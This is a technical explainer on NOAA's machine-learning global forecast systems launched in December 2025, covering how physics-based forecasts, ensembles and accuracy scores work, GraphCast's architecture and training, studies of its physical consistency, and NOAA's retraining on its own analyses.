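# NOAA's machine-learning weather models in live operation

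## What NOAA launched, and how weather forecasts are made

On 17 December 2025 the US National Weather Service, a branch of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), added three global forecast systems to the models it runs every day on a fixed schedule. NOAA considers these its first forecast models to run on machine learning, though one of them uses it only in part. A conventional weather model calculates the forecast from the laws of physics. In the new systems, a neural network trained on decades of past weather takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step on its own output until the forecast reaches the required length.

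The simplest, the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), produces a single forecast. AIGEFS, where the added E stands for "Ensemble", produces 31 slightly different forecasts so forecasters can see a range of possible weather. HGEFS, the hybrid, combines those 31 with 31 from NOAA's physics-based ensemble.

WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reprints NOAA's launch release in full. In the release, NOAA promised forecasters faster and more accurate guidance. It reported that AIGFS finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources that its physics-based counterpart needs. NOAA also reported better forecasts of hurricane tracks, but acknowledged that version 1.0 forecast hurricane intensity less well than the older model.

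NOAA's claim for the AI ensemble is less clear. In one passage of the release, NOAA credits AIGEFS with 18 to 24 hours of extra skill over the physics-based ensemble, so its seven-day forecast would be roughly as good as the older system's six-day forecast. A few paragraphs later, NOAA calls the skill of the two "comparable". *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), the developers' summary of their tests from two months earlier, used the same word. The difference is substantial, because forecasting centers have historically needed about ten years to gain one day of skill.

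### From research project to daily service

NOAA calls these models "operational", which means that they run at the same hours every day, have staff responsible for them, and produce output that outsiders can depend on receiving. Experimental models, by contrast, run when researchers have computer time and are fixed when researchers can get to them. Each run of the AI systems, which forecasters call a cycle, starts from the state of the atmosphere at 00, 06, 12 or 18 hours Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). NOAA puts the results on a public server, and NSF Unidata, a program that supplies weather data to universities, relays the output of all three systems to its own users. Like most US government work, the data are not copyrighted, and private forecasting companies have long built on the output of NOAA's older models.

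The Environmental Modeling Center, the NOAA office that develops the Weather Service's forecast models, built AIGFS with NOAA's research laboratories and the Earth Prediction Innovation Center, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026). NOAA says the Innovation Center contributes software infrastructure and brings in researchers from outside the agency. The developers started with GraphCast, Google DeepMind's neural network for global weather forecasts, and trained it further on NOAA's data.

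All this work falls under Project EAGLE, short for Experimental AI Global and Limited-area Ensemble forecast system. Frolov, Wang and colleagues describe a route from research to daily use in *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*. Scientists inside and outside NOAA develop AI models, EAGLE tests them with the same measures that NOAA applies to its flagship models, and the most promising ones enter a near-real-time demonstration. From there a model can move into operations. Besides global models, the plans include regional ones fine enough to resolve individual storms.

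The first two demonstrations, a single forecast named "Solo" and an ensemble, began in May 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. They ran twice a day. By September, NOAA planned to implement both before the end of the year (Redmon, 2025), and their successors went live in December. Seven months is quick for a weather service; NOAA tested the present core of its physics-based global model for several years before switching to it in June 2019. That model replaced the old one, but NOAA retired no existing model in December 2025. In *NOAA says its new AI-driven weather models improve forecast speed and accuracy* (CBS News, 2025), Weather Service spokesperson Erica Grow Cei says that NOAA does not intend the AI models to replace the traditional ones, and that the AI models draw some of their information from the traditional system.

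### How a physics-based forecast works

Following an older kind of forecast from start to finish makes that dependence easier to see. NOAA's main physics-based model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), divides the atmosphere into columns about 13 kilometers across and cuts each column into 127 layers, up to a height of roughly 80 kilometers. About three million columns cover the Earth, which makes around 400 million cells. Before the model can calculate anything, every cell needs values for temperature, wind, humidity and several other variables.

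Nobody measures the atmosphere at 400 million points, and large parts of it have no recent direct measurement. Weather balloons record temperature, humidity and wind directly, but each samples only a thin path. Airliners report from their cruising routes, and buoys and ground stations cover the surface unevenly. Satellites cover nearly everything, but they measure radiation, and the forecasting system has to infer the temperatures and humidities that produced it.

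Forecasting centers fill the gaps with the previous forecast. A model run that started six hours ago already holds an estimate for every cell, and usually a good one, so the task is to correct that estimate wherever new observations disagree with it. This is data assimilation. The principle fits in one line:

analysis = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = σ_f² / (σ_f² + σ_o²)

Here σ_f is the typical error of the short forecast and σ_o is the typical error of the observation. Suppose the short forecast gives 20 °C, with a typical error of 2 °C, and a thermometer at the same place reads 22 °C, with a typical error of 1 °C. Then K = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and the corrected value is 20 + 0.8 × 2 = 21.6 °C. This is closer to the thermometer reading because the thermometer is more reliable. If the two errors are independent, the corrected value has a typical error of about 0.9 °C, smaller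 than that of either source.

A real system solves this problem for all the cells at once. It also uses statistics on how errors are correlated, so one reading corrects the estimates for neighboring cells too, and a wind measurement can shift the estimate of pressure. The result, called an analysis, is the best available estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. NOAA's Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS) makes a new analysis for every cycle, and both the GFS and AIGFS start from these analyses.

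Analyses also serve as a record of past weather, but centers keep improving the systems that produce them. NOAA gave the GFS a new core in 2019 and increased its layers from 64 to 127 in 2021, and a jump in the archive around either date may reflect the new software more than any change in the weather. A reanalysis avoids this problem because a center runs one fixed version of its system over decades of old observations. Most AI weather models have learned from ERA5, the fifth-generation reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Daryl Kleist, deputy director of the Environmental Modeling Center, told CBS News that the AI models owe much of their gain in skill to training on analyses, many of which came from the older, physics-based numerical systems.

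The GFS starts its forecast from the analysis. It applies the laws of motion to the air in each cell, together with the conservation of mass, heat and moisture. Pressure differences push the air, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and rising air cools until its water vapor condenses and gives off heat. The model uses these rules to calculate how fast every value is changing, advances the values by a short time step, and repeats the calculation from the new state. Meteorologists call this method numerical weather prediction.

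The time step has to be short because a simple numerical scheme becomes unstable if air can cross more than one cell in a step. A jet stream of 100 meters a second crosses a 13-kilometer cell in 130 seconds. At 130 seconds a step, a 16-day forecast takes more than 10,000 steps, while AIGFS takes 64. Halving the width of the cells gives four times as many columns and requires steps half as long, so the amount of computation grows eightfold even if the number of layers stays the same.

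Much of the weather is still smaller than a cell. A thunderstorm may be only a few kilometers across, and the equations cannot represent individual raindrops. The model therefore estimates the combined effect of such things from the overall conditions in the cell, using formulas that scientists have tuned against measurements. These formulas, called parameterizations, are approximations, and they remain a source of error however good the starting analysis is.

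The raw output then goes through post-processing. A cell 13 kilometers wide may contain both a valley town and the ridge above it, and the model gives a single average for both. If its forecasts for the town have been 2 °C too warm on past winter nights, a statistical correction can subtract the 2 degrees. NOAA has long corrected GFS output this way. Finally, human forecasters compare several models with one another and with radar and satellite observations before issuing a public forecast.

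### Why centers run many forecasts at once

Even a perfect model's forecasts would eventually fail, because the analysis is never exact and the atmosphere amplifies small errors. If the analysis puts a young low-pressure system 50 kilometers too far west, the winds around it draw warm, moist air from slightly the wrong place. Clouds then form and release heat in the wrong place too, which changes the pressure and, in turn, the winds. After some days, the forecast may show a storm where the sky is actually clear.

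Small errors in forecasts of large-scale weather double in about two days. At that rate, an error grows 32-fold in ten days, and a center that halves the error of its analysis, at great expense, gains only two days of useful forecast. The growth stops only when the forecast is no closer to the real weather than a map from the same season in another year. Lead time is how far ahead a forecast applies. Nearly every statement about accuracy needs to specify it, since one model can be more accurate than another at three days and less accurate at ten.

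Centers cannot remove the error in the analysis, so they try to measure how it affects the forecast. They make small changes to the analysis, each within the range of its likely error, and run a forecast from each version. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. NOAA's physics-based ensemble, the Global Ensemble Forecast System (GEFS), has had 31 members since September 2020 and uses a grid of about 25 kilometers, coarser than that of the GFS. If 20 of the 31 members predict rain in Chicago on Friday, a forecaster can start with a probability of about 65% and adjust it for the model's known faults.

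Forecasters also use the mean of an ensemble's members and their spread, which is how far the members differ from that mean. The mean is usually closer to the truth than a single member is, because the details on which the members disagree tend to cancel out. In a well-built ensemble, the spread is about as large as the error of the mean turns out to be, so a wide spread indicates an uncertain forecast. If the members stay too close together, the forecast looks more certain than it is. At launch, NOAA's developers were still improving the ability of AIGEFS to produce a range of outcomes, according to the release in WeatherNation.

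### Two measures of accuracy

To say that one model beats another, a center needs a number. The most common one is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the typical size of a forecast's error:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (f − o)² ]

Here f is the forecast value at a place, o is the value that occurred, and N is the number of places. If a model forecasts 12, 15, 9 and 20 °C for four towns and the actual temperatures are 11, 17, 9 and 16 °C, the errors are 1, −2, 0 and 4 degrees. Their squares are 1, 4, 0 and 16, which average 5.25, so the RMSE is the square root of 5.25, or about 2.3 °C. Lower is better. Squaring makes large misses count for far more than small ones, and the fourth town alone contributes 16 of the 21 points of squared error. Forecasters aiming for a low RMSE therefore have a reason to avoid bold predictions, and training a neural network to lower its RMSE discourages them too.

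A low RMSE can also come cheaply. In a season when the weather hardly departs from normal, a forecast of normal temperatures everywhere will do well. The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) removes that advantage by comparing departures from normal:

ACC = Σ (f′ × o′) / √[ Σ f′² × Σ o′² ]

Here f′ is the forecast minus the normal value for the place and date, and o′ is the observed value minus the same normal. Suppose the normal temperatures of the four towns are 10, 14, 10 and 15 °C. The forecast departures are then +2, +1, −1 and +5, and the observed ones are +1, +3, −1 and +1. The products of each pair add up to 11, and the squares add up to 31 for the forecast and 12 for the observations, so the ACC is 11 / √(31 × 12), or about 0.57. A score of 1 means that the two patterns match perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Meteorologists conventionally consider a large-scale forecast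 useful while its ACC stays above 0.6. They usually apply this test to the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometers up, where the broad ridges and troughs that steer the weather show most clearly. On a global grid, both measures also weight each point by the area it represents, because the points are closer together near the poles.

Claims that a model adds hours of skill usually come from plotting such scores against lead time. If one model's ACC drops to 0.6 after eight days and another's does so after nine, the second model has gained a day of skill.

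The ACC also doesn't measure whether a forecast gets the size of the departures right. Suppose a forecast for the four towns had departures of +0.5, +1.5, −0.5 and +0.5, half of what occurred. Its ACC would be a perfect 1, although it understated the departure in every town. That hardly matters in a mild spring week, but a forecast that shows a hurricane with the right pattern at half the strength is a bad forecast, even if its ACC is high.

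The scores also depend on which data a center treats as the truth. Analyses cover every grid point, which makes scores easy to compute, but they are made partly from model forecasts and smooth out local extremes. Thermometer and balloon measurements are independent of the model but don't cover most of the globe. NOAA publishes scores against both analyses and direct measurements for its AI systems.

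### The three systems side by side

The settings below come from Wang and colleagues and, for the two ensembles, from NOAA's page *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*. NCEP, the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, is the part of the Weather Service that runs the models.

| System | Members | Source of the forecasts | Grid | Runs a day | Output interval | Forecast length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
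| AIGFS | 1 | Neural network | 0.25° | 4 | 6 hours | 16 days |
| AIGEFS | 31 | Neural networks | 0.25° | 4 | 6 hours | 16 days |
| HGEFS | 62 | 31 from AIGEFS, 31 from GEFS | 0.25° | 4 | 6 hours | 10 days |

A quarter of a degree is about 28 kilometers at the equator. The north-south spacing is the same everywhere, but the east-west spacing shrinks toward the poles, to about 14 kilometers at the latitude of Anchorage. The AI forecasts are therefore coarser than the GFS's over most of the world. They are also coarser in time, with AIGFS maps six hours apart, while the GFS gives hourly output for the first five days. A line of thunderstorms can form, cross a state and die out between two AIGFS maps.

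HGEFS combines a machine-learning ensemble with a physics-based one and has no neural network of its own. Once both have run, producing HGEFS takes almost no additional computing, but it still requires the physics-based ensemble.

NOAA has made two notable changes since the launch. The National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026), a notice of 17 June 2026, introduced two public websites that plot how the AI systems' forecasts score against observations and analyses. On 27 July 2026, starting with the 1200 UTC cycle, NOAA upgraded AIGFS to version 1.1, whose developers had changed the training to sharpen long-range forecasts and make the model's hurricanes stronger. The National Weather Service announced the upgrade that afternoon.

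NOAA has meanwhile continued its physics-based modeling. On 3 November 2026 it put into operation the Rapid Refresh Forecast System, a numerical model that covers North America on a 3-kilometer grid and starts a new forecast every hour. NOAA built it to predict thunderstorms, tornadoes and flash floods, which are too small for a 28-kilometer grid to resolve.

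## How GraphCast computes a forecast

GraphCast takes in two states of the global atmosphere, six hours apart, and calculates a third state six hours later. Google DeepMind first described the network in 2022 and published it in the journal *Science* the following year. AIGFS has the same architecture but, after NOAA's further training, different parameters. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, write the step as:

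X(t+1) = GraphCast(X(t), X(t−1))

GraphCast computes the forecast, X(t+1), from the current state of the atmosphere, X(t), and the state six hours earlier, X(t−1). For NOAA's 12 UTC run, the inputs are the analyses for 06 and 12 UTC, and the first output is a forecast for 18 UTC. Comparing the two input states shows where a low-pressure system is heading and whether it is deepening. In DeepMind's early experiments, two input states worked better than one, and a third did not help enough to justify the extra memory.

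### The inputs

The states use the same quarter-degree grid as AIGFS output, with 721 rows from pole to pole and 1,440 columns, or 1,038,240 points. In the version NOAA adapted, each point has six variables at 13 pressure levels, from 1,000 hectopascals near sea level to 50 hectopascals, about 20 kilometers up. The variables are temperature, humidity, eastward wind, northward wind, vertical motion and geopotential, which measures how high each pressure level lies. Five more fields describe the surface: air temperature at 2 meters, two wind components at 10 meters, sea-level pressure and precipitation. This makes 6 × 13 + 5 = 83 fields, or about 86 million values per state. DeepMind's original version had 37 levels, 227 fields and about 236 million values.

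The network also receives inputs that it doesn't have to predict. The sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, the local time of day and the time of year follow from the date and place, so the forecasting system can calculate them in advance for every step. Other inputs never change, such as the height of the ground, the map of land and sea, and the position of each point. The network receives no sea-surface temperature, sea ice, soil moisture or cloud water, so its forecasts can reflect their influence on the weather only through the fields it does receive.

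GraphCast first rescales every field by subtracting its long-term mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise geopotential, with values in the tens of thousands, would outweigh humidity, with values of a few thousandths.

### The mesh

GraphCast moves the information from a latitude-longitude grid to a mesh of triangles that covers the sphere almost evenly, and does the main calculation there. The grid is poorly suited to that calculation because its columns converge toward the poles. All 1,440 points in the grid's top row are at the North Pole.

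The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. To refine it, the designers put a new point in the middle of each edge, which splits every triangle into four, and then pushed the new points out to the surface of the sphere. They did this six times. Each refinement keeps the old points and adds new ones between them:

| Refinements | Points | Edges, counted in both directions | Typical edge length |
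|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 60 | 7,050 km |
| 1 | 42 | 240 | 3,800 km |
| 2 | 162 | 960 | 1,900 km |
| 3 | 642 | 3,840 | 960 km |
| 4 | 2,562 | 15,360 | 480 km |
| 5 | 10,242 | 61,440 | 240 km |
| 6 | 40,962 | 245,760 | 120 km |

GraphCast uses the 40,962 points of the finest mesh but keeps the edges of all seven meshes, 327,660 in total. Lam and colleagues call the result a multi-mesh. A point in Kansas might have edges only to its neighbors 120 kilometers away, while a point at a corner of the original icosahedron also has edges that span a sixth of the Earth's circumference.

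### One six-hour step

GraphCast is a graph neural network. In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes with edges connecting some of them. In GraphCast, each node represents a place and holds a list of numbers. During message passing, each node sends a message along each of its edges, then updates its numbers using the messages it receives.

A simple example shows how passing messages between nodes can imitate physics. Suppose each node holds only a temperature, and each message is a tenth of the difference between the sender's temperature and the receiver's. A node at 10 °C with neighbors at 16, 14, 12, 10, 10 and 4 °C receives 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 and −0.6. These add up to 0.6, so the node warms to 10.6 °C. Repeating this at every node crudely simulates heat spreading through a material. GraphCast works the same way, except that each node holds 512 numbers and training determines the rule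 for the messages.

In the first of three stages, the encoder turns the weather at each grid point into a list of 512 numbers and sends messages from the grid points to nearby mesh nodes. Each mesh node receives about 40 messages on average. None of the 512 numbers is assigned a specific meaning, such as temperature or wind.

The second stage, the processor, does most of the work. It passes messages along the multi-mesh 16 times, in 16 layers. Each layer makes these updates:

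e′ = MLP_edge(e, v_s, v_r)

v′ = MLP_node(v_r, Σ e′)

e ← e + e′ and v_r ← v_r + v′

Here v_s is the list of numbers at the sending node, v_r the list at the receiving node, and e the list belonging to the edge between them. The first line computes the message from all three. In the second line, the receiving node adds up its incoming messages and computes a correction to its own list. The third line applies the corrections. The edge's list starts out with the edge's length and direction, so the same numbers can have a different effect when they come from a node to the west than from one to the north.

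MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with two rounds of weighted sums:

MLP(x) = W₂ × swish(W₁ × x + b₁) + b₂, with swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

The weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ are the parameters that training adjusts. Without the curved swish function between them, the two rounds would reduce to a single weighted sum, and the network could not represent processes like condensation, which starts only when the air reaches saturation. Nearly all of GraphCast's perceptrons also rescale their output to a standard range.

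GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, about four-fifths of them in the processor. Each layer has its own parameters, which all the nodes in that layer share. The same formula computes messages between two nodes in Nebraska and between two in Mongolia, so the results differ only if the inputs do. The network can therefore apply what it learned from a storm in one place to storms elsewhere, much as a physics-based model uses the same equations everywhere.

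In the third stage, the decoder returns the information to the grid. Each grid point lies inside one triangle of the finest mesh and receives messages from its three corners. A last perceptron turns the result into 83 numbers, which are the predicted changes over the next six hours. GraphCast adds them to the current state:

X(t+1) = X(t) + Y(t)

Y(t) is the set of predicted changes. Predicting changes gives the network a useful starting point, since an output of zero everywhere is already a forecast that the weather will stay the same.

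### Why long edges matter

Information can cross only one edge per layer, so if the mesh had only its finest edges, 16 layers could carry it about 1,900 kilometers. In six hours, a jet stream of 100 meters a second carries air farther than that, and pressure disturbances, which can travel at nearly the speed of sound, may cover more than 6,000 kilometers.

The long edges remove this limit. A message needs at most six hops to get from any node to a corner of the original icosahedron, three to cross the globe between corners, and six more to reach its destination. Any node can therefore affect any other in at most 15 hops, within a single six-hour step. The long edges add only a third to the number of edges in the finest mesh.

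Lam and colleagues tested the idea by training a second network without the long edges. The full network was more accurate for every variable, except at 50 hectopascals beyond five days. The long edges helped most with geopotential, and with sea-level pressure in the first five days. Without them, GraphCast did not beat Europe's leading physics-based forecast of geopotential at lead times under five days.

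The multi-mesh gives some places more connections than others. Three-quarters of the nodes have six incoming edges, while the 12 original corners have 35 each. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) found patterns inside the trained network that follow the layout of the mesh and often have little to do with the weather. They did not determine whether these patterns make the forecasts worse.

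### From six hours to 16 days

GraphCast extends a forecast by using its own output as input. The second step uses one analysis and one forecast, and every later step uses two forecasts and no new observations. A 16-day forecast takes 64 steps. DeepMind tested the network for 40 steps, or ten days, and NCEP's documentation for an early NOAA test system gives the same limit.

Errors grow from step to step, as they do in a physics-based model. GraphCast was also trained on analyses, and its own forecasts differ from analyses in small, systematic ways, so after several steps the network may be working from states unlike any in its training data. To address this, DeepMind trained the network on forecasts of up to 12 consecutive steps, which cover the first three days. The remaining 52 steps of a 16-day run depend on the network staying stable well beyond the forecast length used in training.

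### What training minimized

Training adjusts the parameters to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible. GraphCast's original loss function is a weighted average of squared errors:

L = (1/B) Σ_d (1/T) Σ_τ (1/G) Σ_i Σ_j a_i × s_j × w_j × (x̂ − x)²

The right end of the formula is the squared difference between a forecast value x̂ and the ERA5 value x. The formula adds up these errors for all fields j, then averages them over the G grid points i, the T forecast steps τ, and the B starting dates d in a batch. DeepMind used 32 starting dates per batch.

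Three weights determine how much each error counts. The area weight a_i, which is also used to compute RMSE and ACC on a global grid, makes an error at 60° latitude count half as much as one at the equator.

The weight s_j, which is one divided by the variance of the field's six-hour changes, makes errors in different units comparable. If temperature at some level typically changes by 2 °C in six hours and the forecast is wrong by 1 °C, the weighted squared error is 1² / 2² = 0.25. If geopotential typically changes by 200 units, an error of 100 units also contributes 0.25. This weighting measures each field's error relative to roughly how hard the field is to predict.

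The third weight, w_j, reflects the designers' priorities. For upper-air variables, it is proportional to pressure, a proxy for air density. An error at 1,000 hectopascals counts twice as much as one at 500, and 20 times as much as one at 50. Among the surface variables, 2-meter temperature has a weight of 1, while the wind components, sea-level pressure and precipitation have weights of 0.1 each. The weights add up to 7.4, so 2-meter temperature accounts for nearly 14% of the total, as much as the temperatures at all upper levels combined.

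In the 37-level version, levels at 50 hectopascals and higher in the atmosphere received only 0.66% of the total weight in the training loss, and GraphCast did comparatively badly there. Lam and colleagues suspect that the weighting is part of the reason but did not establish this.

### The training schedule

The training data were the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. DeepMind also tried the years from 1959 to 1978 but left them out because they barely improved the results. Training had three phases:

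- For the first 1,000 updates of the parameters, GraphCast predicted a single step. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, rose from zero to 0.001.
- For the next 299,000 updates, it still predicted one step, while the learning rate fell gradually back to zero.
- For the last 11,000 updates, the number of steps rose from 2 to 12, going up by one after every 1,000 updates. The learning rate stayed at 0.0000003.

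In the last phase, the training program ran the whole chain of steps before adjusting any parameters. It then traced each error back through the chain to calculate how every parameter had contributed. The program could therefore correct a small flaw in the first step that caused a large error on day three.

Only 3.5% of the training updates used more than one forecast step, but they noticeably changed the network's behavior. Lam and colleagues compared versions whose training had stopped at different points in the last phase. Versions trained with fewer steps tended to be more accurate at short lead times and less accurate at long ones, so the researchers suggested combining several versions, each for its own range of lead times. The full training took about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialized AI chips.

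### The version that NOAA adapted

ERA5 comes out days after the weather it describes, so a network trained only on ERA5 has to start a live forecast from some other analysis. Other analyses differ from ERA5 because they use different models, resolutions and choices of observations, and the network can process those differences as if they were weather.

DeepMind therefore released a second version for operational use, with 13 levels instead of 37. DeepMind trained it on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, then fine-tuned it on HRES analyses for 2016 to 2021. These analyses are the starting conditions for the high-resolution forecast of the European center, ECMWF. According to NVIDIA's documentation, this version outputs precipitation but doesn't need it as an input. That is convenient for a forecasting center because precipitation accumulates over hours and an analysis describes a single moment.

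*GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that NOAA's developers chose the 13-level version because its forecasts were more accurate, thanks to the recent HRES data, and because training it further took less computation. The developers kept its architecture and number of parameters. Canada's weather service had the same problem with its own analyses, but *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) starts from the 37-level network.

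### DeepMind's test on the weather of 2018

GraphCast's best-known results predate NOAA's involvement and come from the 37-level version. DeepMind's researchers developed the network on data up to 2015, used 2016 and 2017 to choose between designs, and then froze their choice. They retrained the network on all the data through 2017 and tested it on 2018, which they had not looked at before.

The researchers compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which was widely considered the best single physics-based forecast in the world at the time. They compared the two systems' RMSE for 69 combinations of variable and level at 20 lead times from 12 hours to ten days, making 1,380 comparisons in total. They left out precipitation because ERA5's precipitation data have known biases.

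To compare GraphCast and HRES fairly, the researchers scored each against the kind of analysis it started from, which was ERA5 for GraphCast and HRES's own analysis for HRES. ERA5 analyses for 00 and 12 UTC include observations made up to nine hours afterward, while those for HRES include only three. The researchers therefore started GraphCast at 06 and 18 UTC, when both analyses include observations from up to three hours later. Beyond 3.5 days, they had to use HRES forecasts from 00 and 12 UTC, which they expected to favor HRES slightly.

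GraphCast had a lower error than HRES in 90.3% of the comparisons. Its errors in forecasting geopotential at 500 hectopascals were 7% to 14% smaller. Most of the comparisons where HRES did better were in the stratosphere. With the levels at 50 and 100 hectopascals excluded, GraphCast was significantly better in 99.7% of the remaining comparisons. At short lead times, HRES was also better over high ground and, for several variables, near the poles.

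Some of GraphCast's advantage could have come from smoothness, which lowers the RMSE. To check, the researchers smoothed each set of forecasts by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still had the lower error in 88.0% of the comparisons, though usually by a smaller margin.

This was a careful test, but it provides little direct evidence about AIGFS, which uses 13 levels, different parameters and NOAA analyses. ECMWF has also improved HRES since 2018. Google now recommends a newer system, WeatherNext 2, for research, and keeps GraphCast available as WeatherNext Graph so that people can compare new models with the published results.

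The newer designs mostly aim to represent forecast uncertainty. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast with two later DeepMind ensemble models, GenCast and FGN, on rainfall in Africa. After statistical correction, GraphCast's overall skill was close to FGN's, but FGN was significantly better at long lead times.

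### How much physics the network has learned

GraphCast predicts a change for each grid point without using equations of motion or conservation laws. In a physics-based model, air that leaves one cell enters another. Neither GraphCast's network nor its loss function requires the predicted changes to balance, so it can lower the pressure over Canada without adding the missing air elsewhere, or predict rain without removing the same amount of water from the air. Any physical consistency in its forecasts comes from regularities in the training data, which a physics-based model helped to produce.

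Meteorologists disagree about how well AI weather models capture the physics of the atmosphere. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) cites Bonavita (2024) for the view that AI models lack the consistency of physics-based models and reproduce smaller weather systems poorly. It also cites Hakim and Masanam (2024) for the view that AI models may encode the dynamics of the atmosphere. Several groups have since tested GraphCast itself, but they mostly used DeepMind's 37-level version, so their results may not hold for AIGFS.

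*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) added up the air, water and energy in ten-day forecasts from every day of 2020. GraphCast lost 0.003% of its dry air a day, equivalent to a drop of about 0.3 hectopascals in average surface pressure over ten days. It also gained 0.18% a day in water relative to ERA5, while HRES lost 0.10% a day. GraphCast's total energy stayed closer to ERA5's than HRES's did, but GraphCast learned from ERA5, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. ERA5's own budgets also don't balance perfectly.

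These leaks are small for a ten-day forecast but would matter in a climate simulation. The relations between variables are more important for the weather. Outside the tropics, for example, large-scale winds blow nearly parallel to lines of equal pressure, a relation called geostrophic balance. Kasteleyn and colleagues found that for the first five days, GraphCast kept its winds and pressures about as close to this balance as ERA5 does. By day ten, the typical mismatch was 2.1 meters a second larger than in ERA5, compared with 0.2 for HRES.

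A forecast can look balanced even if the network has not learned how one variable affects another. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) tested whether four AI models had learned these effects. They let the models run for 30 days, until the forecasts no longer resembled the real weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced the forecast temperatures with the true ones at every step and checked whether the other variables improved. In the real atmosphere, temperature differences largely determine the pressure pattern aloft and therefore the winds, so a model that has learned this relationship should recover much of the wind field.

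In these tests and similar ones with true winds, GraphCast responded least. Diggikar and colleagues put the effect on the variables they had not replaced at 20.5% for GraphCast and between 42.6% and 52.2% for the other three models. When they inserted true temperatures at all 37 levels, GraphCast became unstable. Leaving out the top 11 levels, which count least in the loss function, restored stability. The experiment is harsh because GraphCast was trained on forecasts of at most three days and abrupt replacement creates states that never occur in nature, but the other models did better under the same procedure.

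A model's accuracy does not reliably indicate how well it reproduces such behavior. In *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026) studied the winter circulation around the Arctic, 15 to 20 kilometers up. They searched ERA5 for conditions that reliably precede a strengthening or weakening of this circulation, then checked whether three AI models produced the same average response. Six to ten days ahead, Huawei's Pangu-Weather reproduced the response best, with about half GraphCast's error. FengWu, a Chinese model, had the most accurate temperatures and winds of the three but reproduced the response only slightly better than GraphCast.

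To study how the network represents weather, MacMillan and Ouellette recorded the 512 numbers at every mesh node and used a second neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break them down into a few recurring patterns at a time. One pattern appeared where there were tropical cyclones. Two others rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs. GraphCast may derive the ice extent from the fields it receives, but the evidence so far is only a correlation, and the patterns could instead track something else in the polar regions that changes with the seasons.

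Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, followed 205 cyclones through all 16 layers. In the early layers, the pattern that best marked a storm's position matched its current position. In the deeper layers, it more closely matched the storm's position six hours later. The processor thus seems to move the storm forward gradually, layer by layer. Information about a storm's position, strength and pressure was spread over several patterns rather than held in one.

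The best evidence that these patterns affect the forecast comes from an experiment in which MacMillan and Ouellette changed one. They started GraphCast from the state of the atmosphere on 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida was strengthening over the Gulf of Mexico, and raised or lowered the cyclone pattern in the eighth layer at every step. Raising it strengthened the storm and lowering it weakened the storm, but the track stayed roughly the same and the storm still decayed after landfall. With moderate changes, the winds around the eye also kept the right relation to the pressure, though the researchers had adjusted neither directly. When they raised the pattern by 50%, the storm grew without limit and became physically impossible.

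## How NOAA retrained GraphCast on its own data

DeepMind trained GraphCast on European analyses, but NOAA starts its forecasts from GDAS. Some differences between the two are systematic and persist across seasons.

Suppose GDAS is always 1 °C warmer than ERA5 over some plateau. A network trained only on ERA5 can't distinguish this constant offset from a real warm spell. It may forecast the winds and pressures that would accompany a warm spell, or a drop in temperature toward ERA5's usual values. Either way, the forecast soon departs from GDAS, so its error jumps at the start instead of growing slowly. NOAA's developers call this jump the "initial shock".

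Canada's weather service has published figures that show how large the jump can be. For *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis*, Christopher Subich ran the unmodified 37-level GraphCast on the weather of 2023, starting from ERA5 and then from Canada's own analysis. He scored each forecast against the kind of analysis it started from. These are the typical errors in the height of the 500-hectopascal level, converted to meters:

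| Forecast | Starting analysis | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, unmodified | ERA5 | 4.9 m | 31.2 m | 76.0 m |
| GraphCast, unmodified | Canadian | 8.5 m | 38.7 m | 81.1 m |
| GraphCast, fine-tuned by Canada | Canadian | 5.2 m | 31.7 m | 79.5 m |
| Canada's physics-based model | Canadian | 5.9 m | 37.1 m | 87.6 m |

The change of analysis raised GraphCast's one-day error by 75%, which made it clearly worse than the physics-based model. By day ten the increase was only 7%, because the normal growth of forecast errors outweighed the effect of the change. The one-day error of the 13-level version, which NOAA uses, rose less, by 43%.

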